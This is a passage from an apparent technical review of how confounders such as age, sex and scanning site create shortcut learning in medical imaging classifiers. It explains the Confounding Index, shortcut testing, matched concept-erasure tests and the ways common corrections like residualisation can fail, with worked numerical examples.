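A researcher who has the training data can change the imbalance and retrain the classifier. In the invented phone study, leaving out some of the female controls weakens the link between sex and diagnosis, and leaving out all the female patients and male controls makes it complete. The researcher trains the classifier on each version of the data and tests it on new people. If the classifier can use sex as a cue, a stronger link in training should raise its AUC on test people with the same link and lower it on test people with the opposite link. Ferrari and colleagues used this idea to define a single-number measure, the Confounding Index.

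### How the Confounding Index works

Diagnosis and sex divide the people in a study into four subgroups. Ferrari and colleagues build training sets of 4N people, half of them patients, and vary how many come from each subgroup. A bias parameter B, which runs from 0 to 1, sets the proportions. (The paper calls it b, but that letter already stands for the share of controls who are men.) With N = 50, the training sets look like this:

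| Subgroup | Size | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male patients | N(1 + B) | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Female patients | N(1 − B) | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Male controls | N(1 − B) | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Female controls | N(1 + B) | 50 | 75 | 100 |

B is the same thing as the imbalance a − b, so the phone study corresponds to B = 0.6.

Each trained classifier then scores two test sets. In the favourable one, every patient is a man and every control is a woman. In the unfavourable one, every patient is a woman and every control is a man. A perfect sex detector has an AUC of 1 on the favourable set and 0 on the unfavourable set. The index is the area between the two AUC curves as B goes from 0 to 1:

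**index in one direction = ∫₀¹ [AUC_favourable(B) − AUC_unfavourable(B)] dB**

For a small example, suppose one walking feature is one standard deviation higher in patients and has nothing to do with sex. A second feature is two standard deviations higher in men and has nothing to do with the disease. With plenty of training data, linear discriminant analysis gives these results:

| B | Weight on the sex feature (disease feature = 1) | Favourable AUC | Unfavourable AUC | Gap |
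|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Joining the gaps with straight lines gives two strips, each 0.5 wide. Their areas are 0.5 × (0 + 0.44)/2 = 0.11 and 0.5 × (0.44 + 0.77)/2 = 0.30, for a total of 0.41.

Ferrari and colleagues then divide the area by 1 − (step size)/2, which here gives 0.41/0.75 = 0.55. They do this because the worst possible confounder would mislead the classifier at the slightest bias, so the gap would jump from 0 to 1 immediately. The area under straight lines between three points would then be only 0.75 instead of 1. The correction is right for that extreme case but too large for a gap that grows gradually. In this example, a finer grid gives an area of about 0.42, so the uncorrected 0.41 was nearly right. With steps of 0.1, the correction adds only 5%.

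The area combines the rise of the favourable AUC above its starting value of 0.76 (0.12 in the example) with the fall of the unfavourable AUC below that value (0.29). Both parts are needed because an AUC cannot go above 1 or below 0. If a disease is easy to detect, the favourable AUC has almost no room to rise, even when the classifier has switched to using sex.

Ferrari and colleagues then repeat the procedure with the link reversed, so that women are over-represented among the patients, and take the larger of the two areas as the Confounding Index. In the example, the two areas are equal. The curves must also be monotone, meaning that as B increases, the favourable AUC never falls and the unfavourable AUC never rises. If only one direction meets this condition, its area is the index. If neither does, the index is undefined, and some other confounder probably differs between the groups.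 Because measured AUCs fluctuate, the researchers average over repeated runs and ignore changes smaller than a chosen size.

### Simulations with 100 features

To test the index, Ferrari and colleagues simulated people with 100 features, each drawn at random between −10 and 10. The diagnosis added a constant to two features and subtracted it from two others, and the confounder did the same to different features with a second constant. They varied both constants from 0 to 10 and used logistic regression as the classifier.

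The index increased with the confounder's effect and decreased as the disease became easier to detect. In the small example, doubling the disease's effect also lowers the uncorrected area, from 0.41 to 0.18. When the confounder had no effect on the features, the index correctly stayed near zero however strong the disease signal was. The restricted-permutation measure went wrong in this case.

The two directions gave different results only when the diagnosis and the confounder changed the same features. In one simulation, being healthy added 5 to some features and one value of the confounder subtracted 5 from them. When being healthy was linked to that value in the training data, the two effects cancelled out and the area was negative. When the link was reversed, the effects reinforced each other, as if the confounder's effect were 10. Taking the larger area selects this worse case.

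Overlap causes a problem that these simulations don't show. Ferrari and colleagues assume that a classifier trained on balanced data does equally well on the favourable and unfavourable sets. This assumption fails in Chaibub Neto's model with ten features, where illness and male sex raise every feature by the same amount. The classifier trained at B = 0 has an AUC of nearly 1.00 on the favourable set and 0.50 on the unfavourable one. With plenty of data, a linear classifier learns the same weights at every B, so both curves are flat and the index is about 0.50. A researcher might conclude that imbalanced training data had misled the classifier, when the imbalance had changed nothing. Checking the gap at B = 0 guards against this mistake, because sex imbalance in training cannot cause a gap there.

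### Autism and brain scans

Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to the two ABIDE collections, which cover 2,226 people scanned at 40 sites. They used logistic regression to distinguish people with autism from people without it, based on 296 measurements of brain structure, such as the volume and thickness of particular regions.

| Possible confounder | Confounding Index |
|---|---|
| Handedness | 0.01 ± 0.06 |
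| Sex | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| Scanning site | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
| Age, groups 2 years apart (14–17 and 19–21) | Clearly above 0 |
| Age, groups 11 years apart | Above 0.6 |
| IQ, groups up to about 15 points apart | Almost none |
| IQ, groups further apart | Larger, but below the values for age |

The team concluded that handedness does not confound this task, and that studies restricted to right-handed people may have excluded others unnecessarily. They also warned against ignoring the scanning site. Many studies ignore it because the scanners have similar settings and software reduces the scans to anatomical measurements.

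A variable can be easy to detect and still have a moderate index. The same kind of classifier told two sites apart with an AUC of 0.99, but the index for site was 0.54. The index would approach 1 only if even a tiny imbalance made the classifier ignore autism altogether.

To measure the effect of sex, the team had to match people on age, IQ and site, which left about 150 of the 2,226. Only 142 females in the whole collection had autism. A logistic regression with 296 features is hard to fit on so few people, and its index may differ from that of a classifier trained on thousands. A larger sample could help the model learn sex better, autism better or both, so the index could rise or fall.

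Matching can still be worth the loss of training data. In *Dealing with confounders and outliers in classification medical studies*, Ferrari, Bosco and colleagues (2020) tested an autism classifier on 1,460 new people in the same age range as its training set. They report that a small but well-designed training set produced patterns that held up, whereas a larger, poorly designed one would have produced a classifier specific to its sample.

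### What the index cannot tell a researcher

The index measures how easily a type of classifier could be misled, not what a particular classifier has learned. The 0.54 for scanning site is the same whether a study balanced its sites or scanned all its patients at one hospital. For a finished classifier, one point on the curves is more informative: the two AUCs at the study's own imbalance. In the small example, a classifier trained with the phone study's imbalance of 0.6 has a favourable AUC of 0.92 and an unfavourable one of 0.40, so it ranks a female patient below a healthy man 60% of the time.

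The index is also harder to interpret when the confounder helps to cause the disease, a possibility that Ferrari and colleagues exclude from their model. Any gap between the two test sets counts as harm, even if some use of sex as a predictor would help in screening.

Matching on everything else is the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers can match only on variables they have recorded, and the monotonicity check won't catch every failure to match. If most of the men in a sample came from one hospital, changing the sex imbalance would also change the hospital imbalance. Both curves could still be smooth, but the index for sex would include the effect of the hospital.

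Even without matching, the smallest subgroup limits the size of the training sets. At B = 1, each training set takes 2N people from each of two subgroups, so testing both directions of imbalance requires 2N people in all four. The phone study has 20 female patients and 20 male controls, so its training sets could contain at most 40 people, and that would leave nobody in those two subgroups for testing.

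### Experiments at one extreme imbalance

Many imaging studies skip the curve and train at one extreme imbalance. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, used breast MRI scans from over 900 women with cancer and trained networks to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. They tied the label completely to one variable at a time, for example by taking all the tumour slices from Caucasian patients and all the tumour-free slices from Asian patients. The final test used 150 randomly chosen patients, with no such link. For one of their two networks, the accuracies were:

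| Variable tied to the label | Validation data with the same link | Test data without the link |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The network trained on scans from two kinds of magnet learned to recognise the magnet and almost nothing else, although people can't see the difference in the images. The result was the same in ten repeats with different patients. Ethnicity and menopause reduced accuracy much less, even when they were completely linked to the diagnosis. Part of that small drop may have occurred because those networks had fewer training images than the comparison network.

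Two confounders seem to reduce accuracy more than one. In *MIMM-X*, the training data linked pleural effusion to both sex and age with an imbalance of 0.8. An ordinary network's accuracy was 82.6% on images with the same links, 64.0% on images without them and 42.6% on images with them reversed. When only sex was deliberately linked to effusion, accuracy was 85.4%, 71.5% and 57.4%. But that training set was more than twice as large, which could explain some of the difference.

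A standard test set can fail to reveal the problem. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, repeated the CheXpert experiment that tied effusion to sex in 95% of the training images. The network's AUC again fell to about 0.46 when the link was reversed, but it was 0.79 on both the dataset's own test set and a balanced version of it.

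They also varied the strength of the link between the confounder and the label. In one task, models separated handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9, with the thickness of the writing as the confounder. Up to an imbalance of 0.7, methods designed to prevent shortcuts hardly improved on ordinary training, even on reversed test data. At 0.9, most of them raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10, and at 0.96 the best ones raised it by 0.25 to 0.30. Digits are easy to recognise, so a classifier for a subtle disease would probably have problems at a lower imbalance, and the results for chest X-rays were less regular. Even so, a collapse in performance at 0.9 is weak evidence about a study with an imbalance of 0.15.

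Some imbalances can't be created from the available data. The Alzheimer's study *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* tested two levels of sex imbalance but only one of race imbalance, because it had too few Black participants. Performance fell less for race than for sex, but the race imbalance was milder, so the comparison doesn't show which variable harms performance more.

Another experiment used deliberate imbalance to look for a sign of confounding that can be detected without identifying the confounder. Lal-Trehan Estrada, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Variability as a Signal of Confounding in Medical Imaging Models*, created versions of eye-photograph and brain-MRI datasets with increasing confounding and trained a set of models on each. As the confounding grew, the models' AUCs became more alike, and so did the results on training, validation and test data. One explanation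 is that every model relies on the same easy cue. An easily detected disease could have the same effect, so close agreement is a reason to look for a confounder but doesn't prove that one exists.

### Varying how much the model knows about age

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead vary how much information about age the network's features contain. They define a shortcut as an effect of age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition, unlike Ferrari's model, allows age to be a real cause of the disease.

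An image classifier has a long series of layers that turns the image into features and a short final part, called a head, that turns the features into a prediction. The test works as follows:

1. Add a second head that predicts age from the same features.
2. Multiply the age head's influence on the feature layers by a chosen factor during training. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one pushes that information out.
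3. Measure how much is left by freezing the feature layers and training a simple model to predict age from their output.
4. Measure how strongly the classifier's errors depend on age, separately among people with and without the disease.
5. Repeat with 25 factors and five random starts each, making 125 networks, and check whether those with more age information are also less fair.

The fairness measure in step 4, called separation, is the average absolute value of the slopes from two logistic regressions of the classifier's yes-or-no answers on age, one for patients and one for controls. A value of 0 means no steady trend with age, and 0.02 means that the odds of a positive answer change by about 22% per decade. The measure is a version of the condition R ⟂ C | Y from the previous section.

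The main experiment looked for effusion in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Guessing the average age for everyone was wrong by 13.6 years on average, while a network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4. The features of an ordinary effusion classifier allowed an error of 11.9, so they contained some information about age. The team then removed some people from the training data to widen or close the age gap between those with and without effusion:

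| Training data | Age gap | Correlation between error in predicting age and separation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, wider gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, gap closed | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

A negative correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness is the sign of a shortcut, because it means that networks with less age information are fairer. The effect was strongest with the wide gap and undetectable once the gap was closed. Closing the gap did not reduce accuracy, with an average AUC of 0.883 against 0.882 on the original data.

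The experiment also showed that a network's features can contain information about age without making its errors depend much on age. Among networks whose features predicted age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the separation was equivalent to a 47% change per decade for those trained with the wide gap and 1.6% for those trained without it.

For race, Brown and colleagues trained networks to find an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Networks with more information about race were less fair (correlation 0.47, positive because here a higher number means more information). Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

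The acne result is less convincing. The classifier's errors depended strongly on age, and people with acne were much younger than other patients, but the team concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older people or that the data contain too few of them. However, the correlation of −0.18 for acne is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. With a little over 100 usable networks in each experiment, both figures are uncertain by about 0.1, so the data cannot show that one classifier has a shortcut and the other does not.

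The p-values also depend on how many networks the researchers train. Training 1,000 networks instead of 125 on the same patients could make a negligible correlation significant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its size.

A drop in accuracy can also make a network look fairer, since a network that guesses at random has a separation of zero. In the original effusion data, removing age information improved fairness slightly but lowered the AUC, so part of the improvement could come from the classifier being weaker. The team excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Comparing the separation of networks with equal AUCs would be a stricter check.

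Separation is also useful without the 125 networks. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) measured it for ordinary chest X-ray classifiers while making the training patients younger and the test patients older. It stayed at about 32% per decade for an enlarged heart and 18% for effusion, whether or not the ages differed. After a single pass through the training data, older patients with the disease were already easier to classify than younger ones, and older people without it were harder. We would expect this pattern from a classifier that uses signs of age as evidence of disease.

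Shortcut testing requires the training images and enough computing power to train the network repeatedly. Sharma avoids this by leaving the large image model unchanged and erasing age and sex from its features.

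## Removing age and sex from the model's features

A foundation model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of images so that other people can reuse it for many tasks. RETFound, for example, was trained on 1.6 million retinal images. For each new image, the model computes a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. A developer can build a glaucoma classifier by fitting a logistic regression to these vectors, without changing the model.

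The vectors also contain information about age and sex. In concept erasure, researchers remove that information, retrain the logistic regression and measure how much its AUC falls. A fall could mean that the classifier was using age or sex as a shortcut, or that the signs of disease overlap with the signs of ageing. Sharma designed a test to distinguish between these explanations.

### What erasure does to a feature vector

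If the numbers in a vector are coordinates, each image is a point and the difference between two groups of people is a direction. For the age direction, Sharma subtracts the average vector of people under 60 from that of people aged 60 or over. The sex direction is the difference between the average vectors of men and women. After scaling both to length 1 and making them perpendicular, erasure subtracts the part of each vector x that lies along them:

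x̃ = x − (x · d_sex) d_sex − (x · d_age) d_age

Here x · d means multiplying the matching numbers in x and d and adding the results. For example, if x is (5, 2) and the age direction d is (0.6, 0.8), then x · d = 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, and subtracting 4.6 times d from x leaves (2.24, −1.68). After we do this for every person, older and younger people have the same average vector.

The drop in AUC from erasure is the AUC before erasure minus the AUC after erasing and retraining. A shortcut can cause a drop, as in the previous section's small example, where one walking feature tracks the disease and another tracks sex. With the phone study's imbalance of 0.6, a linear classifier has an AUC of 0.83 using both features and 0.76 without the one that tracks sex.

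Erasure can similarly lower the AUC when the disease and age directions overlap. Suppose glaucoma shifts the two-number vector by one standard deviation in the direction (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to the age direction. Erasure leaves only 0.8 of that shift. If the vectors vary equally in all directions, the AUC among people of the same age falls from 0.76 to 0.71, even though age can't help predict who is ill in that group.

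### The matched erasure test

Because a shortcut is useless among people of the same age and sex, the test repeats the erasure on matched pairs:

1. Measure the erasure cost on everyone.
2. Give each patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, rebuild the two directions and measure the cost again. Do this 100 times to see what removing two irrelevant directions costs.
3. Pair each patient with a healthy person of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Retrain and erase using only these pairs.
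4. Reassign ages and sexes at random among the paired people 20 times, and subtract the average cost from the cost in step 3.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 20 different random pairings and average the results.

The number that comes out is the excess cost:

**excess = cost on matched pairs − average cost with reassigned ages and sexes**

The drop in performance on age-matched people from erasing age and sex, minus the drop from erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes, should be near zero for a shortcut and positive for an overlap. The subtraction matters because some features are so densely packed with information that removing any two directions lowers performance. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex lowered performance on age-matched people by 0.023, but erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop is not evidence of an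 overlap.

Sharma ran the test on three models for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays. The retinal images came from two datasets, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. With two chest diseases, this gives 12 settings. Each cell below shows the range over three models:

| Disease and dataset | Matched pairs | Cost on everyone | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
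|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.001 to 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not run |
| Enlarged heart, X-rays | 1,494 | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| Effusion, X-rays | 3,030 | 0.013 to 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 settings, and by more than erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes did. On PAPILA, where the controls are much younger than the patients, this drop disappeared after matching on age. The classifiers still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so the features contain information about glaucoma.

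After matching on age, a small excess remained for glaucoma with RETFound on ODIR-5K and for an enlarged heart with all three chest models. In each of these four settings, the excess was positive in at least 18 of the 20 pairings, so an auditor who matched only on age would have called it an overlap. It disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex. The classifiers had been using sex, which still predicted the diagnosis among people of the same age.

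The results don't quite support Sharma's description of cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut. Erasure lowered AUC by 0.010 to 0.012 on everyone and by almost nothing on 307 age-matched pairs, the pattern that counts as a shortcut for glaucoma. Cataract differs in how little the shortcut matters, since the models' AUCs were about 0.97 on everyone and still about 0.96 on the matched pairs.

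### Checks with known answers

A test that never finds an overlap is useful only if it could detect one, so Sharma checked the test on data altered in ways that had a known correct result.

One check deliberately increased the age confounding in ODIR-5K. It kept all 316 glaucoma eyes and drew 2,500 controls, either at random or favouring younger people. The second method widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. With RETFound, the performance loss from removal, measured on everyone, rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after matching on age hardly changed (0.006 with random controls, 0.005 with younger ones), as it should when only the confounding increases.

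Another check planted an overlap by shifting the vectors of ill people along the age direction, whatever their age:

| Size of the shift (standard deviations) | Retina: cost on everyone | Retina: excess | Chest: cost on everyone | Chest: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | −0.001 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

In both datasets, the excess grew as the shift increased. It was much smaller than the performance drop on everyone because a retrained classifier can recover much of the erased signal from correlated features. When Sharma instead defined the disease by a person's position along the age direction, the classifier recovered so much of the signal that the test detected no effect.

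A third check looked for false alarms, using invented diagnoses that depended on age and on a random direction unrelated to age or sex. Any loss in performance from erasure should then come from a shortcut. In six attempts, the test produced no false overlaps for RETFound but three for DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained on everyday images. The false excesses reached about 0.005, so Sharma treats that as the smallest excess the test can resolve. In a variant that paired people within one year of age, a false excess reached 0.006.

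### How far to trust the verdicts

No real excess came near 0.005 after matching on both age and sex, and Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every loss in performance. The planted overlaps suggest that this conclusion is much safer for the chest X-rays than for the retinal photographs.

In the chest data, the planted overlaps increased the performance drop on everyone by between 0.025 and 0.052, and the excess by a little under half as much. If an overlap accounted for the whole drop of about 0.02 for an enlarged heart, we would expect an excess of roughly 0.01, but the measured excess for the model used in this check was 0.0002. In the retinal data, the excess grew by only about 8% of the added drop, so an overlap that accounted for the whole 0.022 drop for glaucoma with RETFound would produce an excess of about 0.002, too small for the test to detect.

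The evidence from PAPILA is weaker still. Sharma could match only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. The 0.005 resolution comes from larger datasets, and results on PAPILA vary more by chance. For features from an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% confidence interval for the performance loss on matched pairs runs from −0.029 to 0.033, so a moderate overlap could easily go unnoticed.

Matching also did not control for the hospital or the camera. A classifier that recognised the camera would pass this test, since the test erases only age and sex. One researcher carried out the study and has published the code.

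### Fine-tuning can make a shortcut worse

Developers often go beyond logistic regression and fine-tune a foundation model, which means continuing its training on their own data. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 layers and repeated the measurements with three random seeds:

| | PAPILA, before | PAPILA, after | ODIR-5K, before | ODIR-5K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for glaucoma | 0.826 | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910 to 0.912 |
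| AUC on age-matched eyes | 0.784 | 0.716 to 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.899 to 0.901 |
| Correlation between score and age in eyes without glaucoma | 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

On PAPILA, the overall AUC didn't change after fine-tuning, but the link between score and age in healthy eyes nearly doubled, and the classifier became worse at separating ill from healthy eyes of the same age. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning helped as much on age-matched eyes as on the rest. ODIR-5K is both larger and less confounded by age than PAPILA, so the experiment can't show which of these explains the different results.

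Even before fine-tuning, the classifier's scores on PAPILA tended to rise with age. An ophthalmologist examined the ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores and the ten with the lowest, without knowing the scores or ages. The people with high-scoring eyes were 15 years older on average, but their cup-to-disc ratios, a measure of the hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges, were no higher. She rated the photographs fair or poor in quality for five of the eight high-scoring eyes she assessed and none of the nine low-scoring ones. Cloudier lenses in older people might explain this difference. If so, the classifier could be detecting age through blur.

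### Encoding is not use

Researchers say that features encode sex if a second classifier can predict sex from them. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the disease classifier uses sex. For example, if patients and controls have the same sex ratio, even a perfect sex detector predicts the disease no better than chance.

Sharma's chest X-ray features predicted sex with an AUC of at least 0.99, yet erasing both sex and age from them lowered the diagnostic AUC by no more than 0.026. On PAPILA, DINOv2's features explained 34% of the variance in age and RETFound's explained 65%, but erasure reduced DINOv2's diagnostic performance more.

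A much larger comparison by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, covered 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. For 24 patient characteristics, including other illnesses, they measured how well six models encoded each one and how much AUC a classifier lost without it, averaged over ten findings such as effusion:

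| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | AUC lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The loss depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was linked to the finding than on how strongly it was encoded. The size of the odds ratio between characteristic and finding explained about half the variation in losses, and adding encoding strength explained less than 1% more. The odds ratio is only a rough guide, however. Age and race had almost the same average association with the ten findings, yet the loss from removing age was eight times as large. The size of a loss also doesn't establish its cause. Heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid, so its loss of 0.018 may be largely due to overlap with the findings, but Kim and colleagues did not match patients to test this.

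A classifier can rely on a characteristic such as sex even when removing it from the model's features barely changes the predictions. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained a network on chest X-rays in which 99.5% of the images with effusion came from women and 99.5% of those without it came from men. On balanced test data, the network's accuracy was only 26% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis, so it was clearly relying on sex. But removing the direction that encoded sex from its final features barely changed its predictions, probably because the network had spread the information over many directions.

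The features of the network that relied heavily on sex encoded it only slightly better than those of a network trained on balanced data, which relied on it much less (AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909). A hospital that checked only how well the features encoded sex would have seen almost no difference between the two networks.

### Why a neural network can still recover age

After erasure, older and younger people have the same average vector, which prevents a linear classifier from telling them apart, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose one feature is always 0 in younger people and is −1 or 1 equally often in older people. Its average is 0 in both groups, and ranking people by it gives an AUC of 0.5. But squaring the feature separates the groups perfectly, and even a small neural network can learn an equivalent function.

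Real features can keep information about age that nonlinear classifiers can recover after linear erasure. Sharma tried both the method described above and LEACE, an erasure method that mathematically guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the erased variable from the data LEACE was fitted on. After either method, linear classifiers could no longer predict whether a person was over 60. But for RETFound on ODIR-5K, a network with one hidden layer predicted this with an AUC of 0.721 after LEACE, compared with 0.722 before.

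Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to try to remove sex from the features of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model, but a small network could still predict sex from them with an AUC of 0.994. For BiomedCLIP, a more general medical model, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.794.

Incomplete erasure can still change a classifier's behaviour. Askari and Golnari used small neural networks to classify disease and measured how often they called ill people healthy. With BiomedCLIP's original features, this error rate was 16.7 percentage points higher in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points, and the average AUC for disease fell by about 0.02. So the disease classifiers had been using some of the age information that a linear method can remove, even if a network trained to find age could have recovered more.

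Linear erasure is adequate for Sharma's main test because the disease classifier is also linear. A neural network trained on the erased features may still use age.

### Comparing the parts of the image that matter

Erasure can be applied to features that people can't see. Researchers also often look for suspicious cues in attribution maps, which score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a prediction. This can reveal that a model relies on a ruler beside a skin lesion, but it doesn't work for cues that people can't see.

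Achara and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a statistical comparison, which they call OSCAR:

1. Train three networks: the disease classifier under test, another disease classifier trained on data balanced by sex, and a classifier that predicts sex.
2. Make attribution maps of the same test images for all three networks. Divide each map into regions, such as squares of a grid or named areas of the brain, and rank the regions by their average attribution.
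3. For each network, take the median rank of every region over all the images.
4. Compute the partial correlation between the ranks from the tested classifier and those from the sex classifier, given the ranks from the balanced classifier.

A high partial correlation means that the tested classifier departs from the balanced one in the direction of the sex classifier. For the effusion data with the extreme sex imbalance, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network type and the regions. It was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, also with a strong sex imbalance. As the team reduced the imbalance in the effusion data from 0.99 to 0.2, the correlation fell towards zero.

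An earlier version of the method, in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, subtracted the balanced classifier's ranks from those of each of the other two networks and correlated the differences. Because both differences contain the same subtracted numbers, even three unrelated sets of ranks with equal spread would give a correlation of about 0.5. The reported values for sex, 0.59 to 0.85, are therefore less impressive than they look, and only some of them were significant in a permutation test that allowed for this effect. OSCAR avoids the problem by using a partial correlation.

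To check whether the flagged regions mattered, the team also reduced their influence on the final prediction. In photographs of faces, where a network had learned to use gender to predict hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. In chest X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for another. Sex may affect too much of a chest X-ray for this method to work, and effusions don't always appear in the same place.

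OSCAR needs images that line up with one another, enough data to train a balanced classifier, and an attribution method that reflects what the network does. Its permutation test treats regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance, so its p-values may be too small. The maps are also coarse. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, where fluid often collects, so you can't tell from a high rank for that region whether the network was using the shadow or the fluid.

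## How corrections for the confounder can fail

When an audit finds that a classifier relies on age or sex, its developers usually correct for the variable and report a new AUC. The new AUC needs at least as much checking as the old one. Some corrections leave part of the confounding in place, and a very common one can make the classifier rely on the confounder more, yet readers will assume that the confounder is gone.

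### Six corrections and what they assume

Matching depends on having a control of the same age and sex for enough patients, and on the remaining people resembling those in the clinic. It rarely discards people at random. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting physical strength, where pairing men and women of equal strength would discard much of the data at both ends of the strength range, so the model would learn from a narrower range.

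Weighting keeps everyone but counts some people more than others. In the invented phone study, weighting each male patient and female control by 1.25, and each female patient and male control by 5, gives each of the four groups a total weight of 100. The 20 female patients then count as much as the 80 male ones, and by the usual formula the 100 patients provide only as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. For age, the weights come from a model of how risk changes with age, which has to be right. Weighting can't make up for an empty group, such as the missing Canadian controls in the Bridge2AI voice data.

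Resampling copies people from the rare groups or drops people from the common ones. It makes the same assumptions as weighting, and a flexible model may memorise the people who appear many times. Resampling has to balance diagnosis and confounder together, but many developers balance only the numbers of ill and healthy people, which does not reduce confounding. Roh, Yum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the sampling effect of propensity score matching for reducing selection bias*, compared sampling methods on a health survey of 253,680 people, in which those with heart disease were 0.87 standard deviations older than the rest. Randomly dropping healthy people left the gap at 0.87. Dropping the healthy people who most resembled patients widened it to 1.05, while matching each patient with four controls reduced it to 0.07.

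Matching also made the classifier worse at predicting heart disease in that survey, especially with only one control per patient. This happened because, as described earlier, a classifier can't learn from matched data that the risk rises with age.

In residualisation, developers regress each feature on the confounder and train the classifier on what is left over. This assumes the regression has the right shape, usually a straight line. A more flexible regression can follow curves, but it may also fit chance variation and remove some useful signal. Developers should fit the regression on the training people only. According to *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, fitting it on everyone makes the test set depend on the training set and can bias the result.

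A developer can also give the classifier the person's age or sex as an extra input, hoping it will use the other features only for what age and sex can't explain. This assumes that the link between confounder and diagnosis is the same in the clinic as in the study. If it isn't, the classifier applies the study's imbalance to every new patient, which is probably why adding sex as an input made predictions worse in the experiments by Rao and colleagues.

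The sixth option is to train a neural network to hide the confounder. In *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, a second classifier is trained to predict the confounder from the network's features, while the network is trained to produce features that make that classifier assign equal probability to every value of the confounder. The assumption is that if this classifier fails, any other would too.

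### Residualisation can subtract the disease

Suppose a walking feature is one standard deviation higher in people with Parkinson's and has nothing to do with sex. It needs no correction, and its AUC is 0.76. In the phone study, though, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are ill, so the men's average is 0.8 and the women's is 0.2. A developer who subtracts each sex's average gets these values:

| | Ill | Healthy |
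|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Women | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The correction shrinks the gap between an ill man and a healthy woman from 1 to 0.4, and such pairs make up 64% of all patient-control pairs. The AUC falls to 0.67. The correction also gives women higher values than men with the same diagnosis, creating a link with sex that did not exist before. The same effect may have reversed the link between scores and head motion in Spisak's first attempt to correct brain scans.

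Fitting the regression on controls alone avoids this problem because healthy men and healthy women have the same average here, but it does not prevent the next one.

### Four values that reveal sex

Take a yes/no feature, such as whether a person paused during the walk, that 60% of men and 40% of women have and that is unrelated to the disease. Coded as 1 and 0, it has an average of 0.6 in men and 0.4 in women. Residualisation subtracts these averages:

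| | Feature present | Feature absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0 |
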